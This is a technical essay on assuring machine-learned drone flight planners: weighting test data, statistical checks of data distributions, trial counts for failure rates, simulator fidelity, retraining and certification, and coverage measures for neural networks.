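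### Weighting the tests

Take 6,000 test flights, with 1,000 in each of the hospital's six wind-speed bins. The planner returns an unacceptable route in 1 test per 1,000 in each of the five lower bins, and in 50 per 1,000 in winds of 10 to 12 metres per second. That makes 55 failures in 6,000 tests, or 0.92%. But if only 1% of real deliveries take place in such strong wind, the failure rate in service is

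$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.00149$$

or about 0.15%, a sixth of the measured rate. Tests flown only in lighter winds would err in the other direction and give 0.10%.

The developer can keep the extra strong-wind tests and correct the average by weighting each test by its condition's share of real flights divided by that condition's share of the tests. Each strong-wind test gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ (1/6) = 0.06, and every other test gets 0.99 ÷ (5/6) = 1.188. The 55 failures then count as 5 × 1.188 + 50 × 0.06 = 8.94, and dividing by 6,000 gives 0.149% again. Oversampling is still useful because 6,000 flights drawn in their real proportions would include only about 60 in strong wind, with about three failures, which is too few to measure a 5% failure rate well.

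Reweighting works only if the developer knows the real proportions. If strong wind affects 3% of deliveries rather than 1%, the failure rate in service is 0.25%. Reweighting also cannot correct a problem inside a bin, for example if every strong-wind test used a wind of exactly 10 metres per second. The developer should also report the failure rate for each bin, because even if strong wind affects only 1% of flights, a third of the failures would happen on those flights.

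### Comparing data with a target distribution

EASA expects applicants to check statistically that their data follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* proposes a procedure that combines this check with the completeness check from the VerticalCAS study. The developer first compares the distribution of each parameter with a target, adds data if the two differ too much, and then looks for missing combinations. If any are missing, the developer adds data and starts again.

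The steps come in this order because correcting the distribution changes which combinations the data contain. Adding examples to fill empty combinations also changes the distribution, which is a serious difficulty when the combinations are rare. If a combination occurs on one flight in a million, a data set that includes it in the right proportion needs about a million flights. Using weights, or keeping separate data sets for the two purposes, would avoid the problem.

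The target distribution should come from real-world records where these exist, and otherwise from a reference simulation, a physical assumption or expert judgement. For each bin $x$, the developer then compares the target share $P(x)$ with the share in the data $Q(x)$, using two measures:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \qquad\qquad V = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{\left(Q(x)-P(x)\right)^2}{P(x)}}$$

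The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the second is Cramér's V. Both are zero when the shares match. The paper suggests treating a KL divergence below 0.05 or a V below 0.10 as excellent, and a KL divergence of at least 0.50 or a V of at least 0.40 as a failure. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves, and they are not EASA's. To pass, a parameter must have at least one example in every bin and good results on both measures.

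The researchers applied this to 1.97 million rows of simulated data from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS:

| System and parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.038 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.551 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
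| Horizontal: distance | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41% | 1.116 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.160 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters pass. The researchers also tried the standard chi-squared test, which EASA suggests, but it rejected even the time to closest approach in VerticalCAS, whose distribution matches its target almost perfectly. With so many rows, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Cramér's V avoids this problem by dividing the chi-squared statistic by the number of rows.

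The failures are harder to interpret because the researchers assumed the target distributions. Most of the altitude differences in the data are within 500 feet of zero, while the target is a much broader bell curve. The paper acknowledges that real encounters also cluster near zero, so the mismatch may be due more to the target than to the data.

Neither measure is sensitive enough to a shortage of rare conditions. A set of 10,000 delivery flights might include only one in strong wind when there should be 100, with the rest spread evenly over the lower bins as the target requires. Every bin would still contain an example, and the data would score "excellent" on both measures, with a KL divergence of 0.036 and a V of 0.099. The 6,000 evenly divided tests are much more informative about strong wind, but they score worse, with a KL divergence of 0.14 ("good") and a V of 1.57 ("fail"). A developer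 should therefore set a minimum number of examples for each dangerous condition, separately from any measure of overall fit.

The method also examines one parameter at a time, so the hospital's data could have the right number of cold flights and the right number of windy flights, but none that were both. Flight planning has an advantage over collision avoidance here, because a local weather station may have years of records of temperature and wind together. Comparable records of low-altitude drone traffic will be harder to find.

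### How many trials a failure rate needs

Passing every test doesn't show that a planner never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the developer needs enough trials to make this chance 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a target of 1 in 10 million requires about 30 million. At 100 deliveries a day, the hospital would need 300 days for the first target and 820 years for the second. If a hundred computers each simulated one flight per minute, the times would fall to five hours and 208 days. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, to about 4.7/p, where p is the target failure rate.

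The trials must also be independent, but simulated flights often share a map or a weather pattern. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes 1,024 simulated drone flights, with 64 combinations of wind and route on each of 16 computer-generated city maps. If all 1,024 flights had succeeded and were independent, they would show a failure rate below 0.3%. But there are only 16 independent cases for estimating how often the system would fail in a new city. Sixteen successes would show only that it fails in fewer than about 17% of cities like these.

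Aviation's safety targets are often far stricter. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. Airliners fly about 75 million hours a year worldwide, so even a full year of those flights could not confirm such a rate.

Developers can reduce the number of trials needed by starting each one in a dangerous situation. If one delivery in 1,000 involves a conflict with another aircraft, then 30,000 simulated conflicts without a failure would support a rate of 1 such failure in 10 million deliveries. This assumes that the one in 1,000 figure is correct and that the simulated conflicts resemble real ones. If conflicts are actually five times as common, the same tests support a rate of only 1 in 2 million.

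### What generalisation bounds add

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network will perform on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest covers every network that the training program could have produced. If there are $M$ possible networks and $n$ independent training examples, then with 95% confidence the difference in error rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

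A small network might have 10,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, which gives $2^{80{,}000}$ possible networks. With 200,000 examples, the bound is 0.37. A network that makes errors on 2% of its training data would then be guaranteed an error rate of at most 39% on new data. With a million weights the bound rises to 3.7, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

The bound is loose because it must hold for the worst possible network, including one that has only memorised its examples. Other bounds use properties of the particular network that training produced, such as the size of its weights, and can be much tighter. The MLEAP Consortium tried several of these on its aviation cases. Some gave precise results for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights predict worse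 performance for networks that generalise better.

A tight bound gives the developer another reason to expect good test results to continue in service, but it can't make up for unrepresentative data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), explains that a performance guarantee requires inputs in service to come from the distribution identified during development. This is one reason to detect unfamiliar inputs in flight.

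They also warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the developer controls for this. If the developer tries 20 planners and keeps one that passes every test, that planner may have been lucky. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 after choosing among 20 planners, the developer would need about 60,000 trials instead of 30,000.

### Data that the policy helps to create

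In reinforcement learning, the policy and the simulator together generate the training data, so changing either one changes the data. The developer therefore has to check both whether the simulator generates realistic weather, destinations and traffic, and which situations the finished policy leads the drone into.

Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, replaces the usual data sets with three plans. The training plan covers the simulator and how each training run starts and ends. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the policy. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they work. AMLAS-RL applies the usual data requirements to the simulator, which must reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating conditions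 and supply the same kind of inputs as the real system. The training plan must also ensure that the policy revisits situations often enough to learn from them.

Training runs don't need to be as realistic as tests. The study's simulated wheeled delivery vehicle had energy for only 250 time steps, but a training run could last 500, which gave the policy more opportunity to explore. The tests ended when the energy ran out.

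The example also shows how little a few hundred trials can establish. The developers measured a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 random trials, just above the required 60%, and the independent team measured 60.8% in another 500. A simplified probabilistic model that the team built from 5,000 trials gave 60.4%. Imrie and colleagues treat these results as showing compliance. But the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 trials and at least 1.4 for the model, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The team measured 57.6% in 250 trials near the obstacle, but the margin there is 6 points, so that result doesn't firmly establish a failure either.

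The simulator's accuracy is not an issue in the example, because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

#### Staged training

In *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, Davies and Sagoo (2025) propose training a drone's policy in stages of increasing complexity and uncertainty. They argue that this leads to safer and more predictable behaviour, which is easier to verify. A delivery drone might first learn to fly around fixed obstacles in still air, then in steady wind, then in gusts, and finally among other drones.

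The clearest benefit of training in stages is that the developer can test the policy after each one. If the policy starts turning too tightly around buildings once gusts are added, the developer should look first at that stage for the cause. Later training can also damage what the policy learned earlier, so the developer should repeat all the previous tests each time. Only the final policy will fly, and it needs the full set of tests however it was trained. Comparing it with a policy trained on all the conditions at once would help show whether the extra stages are worth the effort.

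### Searching for failures

Random simulations mostly produce uneventful flights. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely ways a system could fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a paper on ships, cites an early use of the method by Lee and colleagues, who searched for the most likely flight paths on which a prototype collision-avoidance system would fail to prevent a mid-air collision. The method suits neural networks because the tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

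The search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It tries different sequences of disturbances and favours the more probable ones that cause a failure. If gusts are independent and follow a bell curve, and $z_t$ is the size of the gust at time $t$ in standard deviations, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest $\sum_t z_t^2$. A crash that requires one gust of 4 standard deviations has a sum of 16. A crash that requires five consecutive gusts of 1.5 standard deviations has a sum of 11.25, which makes it about 11 times as likely, but an engineer who tested only extreme gusts would miss it.

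A tester can also introduce faults directly. *RflyUT-Sim* (2025) presents a simulator of low-altitude drone traffic that lets testers add severe weather, flying obstacles and malfunctioning drones. The simulator would be useful for testing a planner that revises routes in flight, since the tester could close a corridor or disable a nearby drone partway through a delivery.

The failures from such a search are deliberately unrepresentative, so their number doesn't directly measure the failure rate. Forty crashes may all be variations on one fault, and a search that finds none may have looked in the wrong places or stopped too early. The search is most useful for finding faults to correct. After correcting them, the developer still needs a separate set of random trials to estimate the failure rate.

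### Errors in simulated wind and traffic

Small errors in a wind model can have large effects. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), an FAA-sponsored report by several universities, describes simulated flights of a small fixed-wing drone through the streets of Manhattan. The researchers calculated the wind around the buildings and measured how far it pushed the drone off its planned path:

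| Wind strength | 37th Street | 34th Street | 2nd Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 15 ft | 24 ft | 25 ft |
| 25% stronger | 16 ft | 51 ft | 43 ft |
| 50% stronger | 28 ft | 70 ft | 63 ft |

With 25% more wind, the deviation hardly changed on 37th Street but more than doubled on 34th Street, so a developer who knew that a simulator's wind was 25% too light couldn't correct the results with a single factor. A deviation of 51 feet would use up about half of the hospital's 30-metre clearance from obstacles, even if the planner had chosen a compliant route. The drone in these simulations had a conventional controller, but the same problem would affect a learned planner that assumes the drone will follow its route closely.

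Developers of collision-avoidance systems use encounter models, which generate realistic pairs of flight paths for aircraft that come close to each other. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers build these models by finding close encounters in radar records, extracting quantities such as speed and altitude, and fitting a probability distribution that preserves the relationships between them. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. One set of models used nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States.

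These models alone aren't enough for flight planning. A collision-avoidance system is most active in the final minute before a possible collision, while planning requires a forecast of traffic along the whole route. New types of aircraft also have too few flights for an accurate model, so researchers have to use expert judgement. Operators' shared flight plans may eventually provide better data, but they will reflect the planners in use at the time. If a hundred drones use the same learned planner, retraining it changes the traffic each drone encounters as well as how each drone responds.

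Accident records could help the developer decide which failures to simulate, but ASSURE reports that data on drone hazards and accidents are scarce. It recommends a risk assessment method that needs little data. The method calculates where a drone could end up after a fault and compares those places with a map of hazards, but it still needs estimates of how often faults happen. ASSURE cites failure rates of up to 0.022 per flight hour for some drones, or about one failure per 270 ten-minute deliveries. A simulator in which every sensor and motor always works would not be representative of such a drone.

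### Evidence from flight tests

The direct way to check a simulator is to repeat real flights in it. Barrows and colleagues did this with 17 runs from their helicopter tests of NASA's conventional planner. They scored each run's similarity partly on when the planner detected a conflict and which types of solution it offered. The average was 89.6%, with individual scores from 59% to 98%, but it covers only 14 of the 17 runs. The researchers excluded two runs that lacked the events needed for scoring and a third because the simulation obviously differed from the flight.

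They also had to give the simulator the same incorrect wind data that the planner had received in flight, an error they noticed only afterwards. With the correct wind data, some of the odd behaviour disappeared. A fairly accurate simulator can therefore still fail to predict a flight if the planner receives faulty data that nobody expected. Only one aircraft in the test used the planner, so the test couldn't show how several such planners would react to each other.

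Simulation is less reliable when something on the aircraft fails. ASSURE compared a real drone with a simulated one after making the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, less effective. After a moderate reduction, the real drone followed its path less accurately, while the simulated one followed it almost as well as before. After a severe reduction, the real drone lost its path completely, while the simulated one swung from side to side across it.

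The best results for learned systems come from flight controllers, which keep an aircraft on a given path. ASSURE describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that varied the aircraft's characteristics. In flight, its typical altitude error was 0.9 metres, compared with 4.7 metres for a popular commercial autopilot. It also worked on a different aircraft from the one simulated in training. These results may not apply to planners, because a controller corrects small errors many times a second, while a planner may commit the drone to a route for several minutes.

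The results for learned navigation are less encouraging. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a review of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, reports that policies trained in simulation often fail to transfer to real aircraft. *AutoFly* (2026) tested a camera-based navigation model on real drones after training it on different mixtures of data:

| Training examples (simulated + real) | Test location | Success | Collision |
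|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1,000 | Indoors | 10% | 40% |
| 5,000 + 1,000 | Indoors | 25% | 65% |
| 10,000 + 1,000 | Indoors | 60% | 30% |
| 10,000 + 1,000 | Outdoors | 55% | 35% |

Simulated data improved the success rate at each step. But the first 5,000 examples also raised the collision rate from 40% to 65%, which a developer who looked only at successes would have missed. Even the best version collided on about a third of its flights. Much of the difficulty probably comes from interpreting camera images, which a planner working from maps before take-off doesn't have to do.

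Developers often vary the simulator during training so that the policy doesn't depend on its exact details. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes blurring the simulated images, varying the drone's mass by up to 10% and adding errors of about 5% to its movements. A delivery drone's payload could change its mass by much more. These ranges were also chosen to improve training, so a developer shouldn't use them to estimate a failure rate in service without checking how often such variations occur.

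Another remedy is further training on real data. *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (2026) reports that a policy from simulation had trouble on real drones because of delays, calibration errors and imperfect sensing. The researchers trained it further to imitate a cautious controller based on A*. The policy was best early in this training and tended to get worse after that. They report results for the best version, which are probably somewhat optimistic if they chose and evaluated it on the same flights.

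### When data go out of date

Even a representative data set describes past conditions, which may change. Some changes affect only how often each condition occurs. If the share of the hospital's deliveries flown in strong wind rises from 1% in summer to 4% in winter, the failure rate in the earlier example doubles from 0.15% to 0.30%, although the planner is the same. The developer can predict this without new tests by changing the weight given to each condition. Using a full year of weather from the start would be better still.

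Other changes affect what happens in a given condition. A new tower can create strong gusts in a street that used to be sheltered, even when the forecast is the same. The hospital can add the tower to its map, and the rule on obstacle clearance will work as before. But a network that learned to predict energy use before the tower existed may now be wrong, and reweighting the old data will not reveal the error. The hospital should compare predicted with actual energy use after each delivery and look for places where the error is growing.

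TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry, relies on assumptions about traffic from the 1990s. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS began to issue many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew denser. Its rules interact in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. Its successor, ACAS X, stores its decisions in a table, so developers can update it by loading a new one. A retrained network would be just as easy to install, but the developer would still have to show that it is safe.

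Whether retraining reopens an approval depends on the kind of approval and the effect of the change. Loading a new map or weather forecast with values inside the ODD leaves the network unchanged, but retraining alters it, so the old test results no longer describe the planner in use. The developer would have to repeat the 30,000 trials, preferably with new test cases if earlier versions were already tested on the old ones.

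For a drone with a type certificate, European and American rules distinguish minor design changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, from major ones. A developer could hardly call retraining a planner a minor change before testing the result. An operator with a European authorisation must apply for an update after any significant change to the operation or its safety measures. Retraining would probably count as significant if the authorisation relies on the planner to keep drones away from crowded areas, and extending the hospital's flights to a new, more densely populated city certainly would.

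The drawbacks of frequent retraining could therefore outweigh its benefits. When the new tower goes up, the hospital could exclude the streets around it from the learned planner's ODD and use its conventional planner there. It could then collect a year of data near the tower and retrain once.

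## Structural coverage of software and of neural networks

Even if a data set contains examples of every condition in the ODD, it may not show which parts of the planner's program the tests ran. Developers of conventional software find this out by measuring structural coverage.

Code that no test ran needs an explanation. Suppose no test reached the branch of a planner that considers alternate landing sites. If a requirement mentions alternates, the testers forgot it and should add a test. If no requirement does but the branch is useful, somebody should write one. In other cases, the code may be something that should have been removed, such as a line a programmer added while debugging to skip the battery check for drone number 7. Testers working from the requirements would never look for such a line, so measuring coverage is one of the few ways to find it.

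### What DO-178C asks for at each level

At design assurance level D, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, so the tests must make every decision, such as the one in an `if` statement, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), so the tests must also show that each condition within a decision independently changes the outcome. At levels A to C, the developer must also show that the tests exercised the data and control connections between software components. DO-278A has similar requirements for ground software.

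For example, a planner might accept a route only if the battery is sufficient and either the wind is acceptable or an alternate landing site is available:

```
accept = False
if battery_ok and (wind_ok or alternate_available):
    accept = True
```

One test with all three conditions true runs every line. A second test, with only `battery_ok` changed to false, completes decision coverage. MC/DC needs four tests:

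| Test | battery_ok | wind_ok | alternate_available | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the battery, tests 1 and 3 only in the wind, and tests 3 and 4 only in the alternate. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition independently affects it. A decision with $n$ independent conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests, so one with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests instead of the 1,024 for every combination.

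The extra tests can find mistakes. If the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`, the two tests for decision coverage would still pass, but Test 1 would fail because the faulty code would reject a route with acceptable wind and no alternate. But coverage can't show that code is missing. If the programmer had forgotten to check the wind, the tests could still cover all the remaining code, and only a test written from the wind requirement would expose the mistake.

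### Why one test can cover a neural network

The program below is a complete neural network. It predicts a flight's energy use, as a percentage of a full charge, from the headwind in metres per second and the payload in kilograms. Each of its three units is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

```
W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 4]]
b = [0, -1, -14]
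v = [2, 5, -6]

def predicted_energy(headwind, payload):
    total = 30
    for i in range(3):
        z = W[i][0] * headwind + W[i][1] * payload + b[i]
        if z > 0:
            total = total + v[i] * z
    return total
```

One test, with a headwind of 5 and a payload of 0.5, covers all of this code. The first unit's sum is positive and the other two are negative, so the test exercises both the true and false outcomes of the `if`. The `if` contains only one condition, so the test also achieves MC/DC. Some code generators write out each unit separately instead of using a loop, which produces three `if` statements. Covering those takes two tests, one with every unit off and one with every unit on.

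Now suppose the first two units are right and the third is a mistake. It switches on only when the headwind plus four times the payload exceeds 14, and the training data contained no such flights. A unit that never switches on doesn't affect the training error, so training left this one with its initial random weights.

| Headwind | Payload | Units on | Prediction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
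| 5 | 0.5 | first | 40% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | none | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 1.9 | all three | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| 12 | 1.5 | all three | 32.5% | 56.5% |

The first three tests cover the code completely in either form, and they pass if the requirement allows errors of up to 5 percentage points. The fourth prediction is wrong by 24 points. If the drone took off with a 60% charge, the planner would predict 27.5% at landing and approve the flight, but the drone would land with 3.5%, below the 10% reserve.

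Larger networks have the same problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Kuhn and colleagues say that MC/DC doesn't fit neural networks, and ask what perfect code coverage shows about the response to rare inputs. In the example it shows nothing, because the same few lines process both common and rare inputs.

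A stricter measure would count activation patterns, the combinations of units that are on and off. Within one pattern, a ReLU network computes a single linear formula, so a pattern is a little like a path through conventional code. A network with $N$ units has up to $2^N$ patterns. For the three units here, that limit is eight, but only six patterns can occur, because the third unit switches on only in headwinds above 6 metres per second, when the first is already on.

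A network with 300 units could in principle have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Geometry rules out most of them, but a network with eight inputs and a single layer of 300 units can still have about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. Trying each pattern once would take 48 years at a million tests per second. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the error can vary within a pattern. The last two tests in the table have the same pattern, but the error is 3.6 points in one and 24 in the other.

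### Coverage measures for networks

Researchers have proposed many measures that use the network's internal values and are harder to satisfy than code coverage. The original is neuron coverage, from *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of units whose output $a_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input $x$ in the test set $T$:

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t\,\}\right|}{\text{number of units}}$$

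*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage, with units in place of statements. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, ten random inputs ran every line of code but activated fewer than 34% of the units. Even 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three digit-recognition networks. *DeepXplore* concludes that neuron coverage measures how comprehensive the tests are much better than code coverage does. The results show that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy, but that alone doesn't make it better at revealing mistakes.

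DeepGauge, a set of measures that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, uses finer ranges. The developer first records the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data, then checks where the test outputs fall. The table applies these measures to the energy network, using only the test with a headwind of 7 and a payload of 1.9:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Units with an output above 0.25 | 3 of 3 |
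| k-multisection coverage (k = 4) | Quarters of the training ranges that contain a test output | 2 of 8 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Upper and lower training limits that a test output goes beyond | 1 of 6 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Upper training limits that a test output goes beyond | 1 of 3 |
| Top-k coverage (k = 1) | Units with the highest output in their layer | 1 of 3 |

The third unit always output 0 in training, so it has no range to divide into quarters. The boundary measures come closest to revealing the mistake, because this unit is the only one that exceeds its training range. However, its upper limit counts as covered under these measures after a test that found an error of only 3.6 points, so a tester trying to raise the score would move on to other units.

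Some of the boundary targets are also impossible to reach. A ReLU can't output less than 0, so no test can go below the lower limit of any unit in this network. *DeepHunter* (2018) describes a program that searches for inputs that raise coverage. The initial test inputs covered only 0.1% of the boundary targets of one image network, and the search raised boundary coverage of another from 0.04% to 3.1%. A developer can use an uncovered line of code to work out where to look for a missing test or requirement, but an uncovered boundary may be unreachable, and even if it isn't, nobody can say what kind of flight would reach it.

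Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating a unit in one layer as the condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. For each pair, the tester must find two inputs between which both units switch on or off but no other unit in the first unit's layer does. Two neighbouring layers of 50 units each have 2,500 such pairs. A tester can read the requirement to see what the outcome should be for `wind_ok`, but a single unit usually has no meaning that could be written into a requirement. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews this and the earlier measures and finds that it is still not well understood which of them can show that a network has been well tested.

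Surprise measures compare each test with the training data. The outputs of a chosen set of units for one input form its activation trace. One version, likelihood-based surprise, estimates how densely the training traces fill the space around the new trace $\alpha(x)$, and takes

$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log \hat f(\alpha(x))$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated density. Another version uses distances between traces. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into buckets and counts how many contain a test.

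These measures do better on the example. The trace for the most dangerous test is (12, 0.5, 4), and its distance to the nearest possible training trace is about 4.0. For the test with an error of 3.6 points, the distance is only 0.6. But a network doesn't always err on surprising inputs, and it can err on familiar ones. The common distance-based version compares distances to examples in the same class with distances to examples in a different class, so it is better suited to a network that classifies images than to one that predicts energy.

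### Does higher coverage find more faults?

By 2019 researchers had begun to doubt the usefulness of neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage is only weakly correlated with a network's resistance to small changes in its input. The same year, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. They suggested that high-coverage tests had found errors mostly because the test generators searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail.

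*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison of two ways to generate tests. One is designed to raise coverage, and the other uses the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to increase the error. The gradient method found more defects and led to more robust networks. However, retraining on its examples didn't repair the defects that the coverage method had found, so the two methods find somewhat different defects.

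*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey, counts 19 empirical studies by May 2025. Most of the evidence on neuron-based measures is discouraging, and surprise coverage does somewhat better. Yan and colleagues (2024), for example, compared test sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the proportion of errors, while neuron-based coverage didn't. Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared coverage with how often networks failed metamorphic tests. Some measures correlated with the failures, but not consistently across metamorphic relations, data sets and test-set sizes. A developer therefore couldn't count on a correlation found for headwind tests to hold for tests that remove a no-fly zone.

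Little of the work in the survey resembles flight planning. Of the studies, 64 use MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and 48 use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Few use tables of numbers or reinforcement learning. In one exception, Shi and colleagues measured coverage of the situations a reinforcement-learning policy encounters. Sequences that covered more situations tended to earn lower rewards, so the researchers chose them as tests. This method could help find bad routes, although a low reward doesn't necessarily mean the policy broke a requirement.

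#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested coverage measures on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They compared inputs that cause errors with inputs containing harmless noise, a useful control because any unfamiliar input may produce new internal values. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. The measures were much better at detecting variety, correctly reflecting the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the range of categories in 30. Using neuron-based coverage to guide the search for tests produced slightly more adversarial examples (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction).

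Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how much the units' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5.

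Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer wouldn't know when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, mutation testing. A tester creates faulty versions of a network, called mutants, and checks how many the tests can distinguish from the original. The mutation score is the fraction detected. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that ordinary test images revealed faults better than slightly altered images that leave the network's answers unchanged. Of 101 mutants, the ordinary images detected 44 and the altered ones 46. This result doesn't support the assumption behind the coverage comparison, though a difference of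 two mutants doesn't show that altered images are better.

The experiment closest to flight planning comes from medicine. *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that turn camera images into electrical signals for implants in the eye or brain. Like a planner, these networks must keep their outputs within hard limits, here on the charge at each electrode, the total current and the number of active electrodes. The test program repeatedly altered an image and ran the network on the result. If the new image increased coverage, the program kept it for further changes. It also recorded any output that broke a limit.

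The researchers compared six new coverage measures, five neuron-based measures, and four simple strategies, giving each the same running time. The two best measures use only outputs. One divides each output into ranges, and the other records how close each output comes to a limit and how far it goes past it. Both found more violations, and more varied ones, than neuron coverage or random testing. One simple strategy repeatedly made small changes to the input with the most violations. It found a huge number of violations, but nearly all of them were alike.

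The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Downing and colleagues tuned their own measures in short trials but took the settings for neuron coverage from earlier papers. Even so, the method would suit a planner with written limits. If a route may use at most 90% of the charge and uses 81%, its ratio to the limit is 0.9. A tester could divide the range of this ratio into bins, do the same for obstacle clearance, and keep changing the wind, payload and closed zones to fill the empty bins. Each case would need to be physically possible, or testers might waste time on weather that never occurs.

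Measures of variety also work well for choosing which test inputs to run. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing tests for 13 networks, with five kinds of change in the input data. For one of its three testing objectives, methods that encourage varied inputs beat those designed for that objective. This is another reason to work on varying the test flights before looking at individual neurons.

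Developers who still want to use the internal measures may find them awkward to run. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) present a tool that runs neuron coverage, surprise measures, mutation testing and several others through one interface. They built it because the existing programs have different setup requirements and some methods have no public program. They don't report which measure finds the most faults. Mutation testing looks the most useful of these for a flight planner, because the developer can choose realistic mistakes to introduce. The developer could train one version with the sign of the headwind reversed and another without any cold-weather flights, then check whether the tests detect the mistakes. Each version takes another training run, though, and tests that catch these mistakes may miss others.

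### Unintended function

Given these results, a developer could reasonably give up on structural coverage of networks and rely on data coverage and behavioural tests. Counting input combinations, as Kuhn and colleagues do, is one way to measure data coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* recommends that measures for black-box testing target inputs and outputs. The FAA's list of properties for applicants to address, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, includes data completeness but not neuron coverage.

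This approach works well on the energy network. Counting the data by wind and payload would show an empty bin for headwinds of 10 to 12 metres per second and payloads of 1 to 1.5 kilograms. A developer could fill it with a few simulated flights, and the tests would then expose the third unit's mistake without anyone needing to understand the unit.

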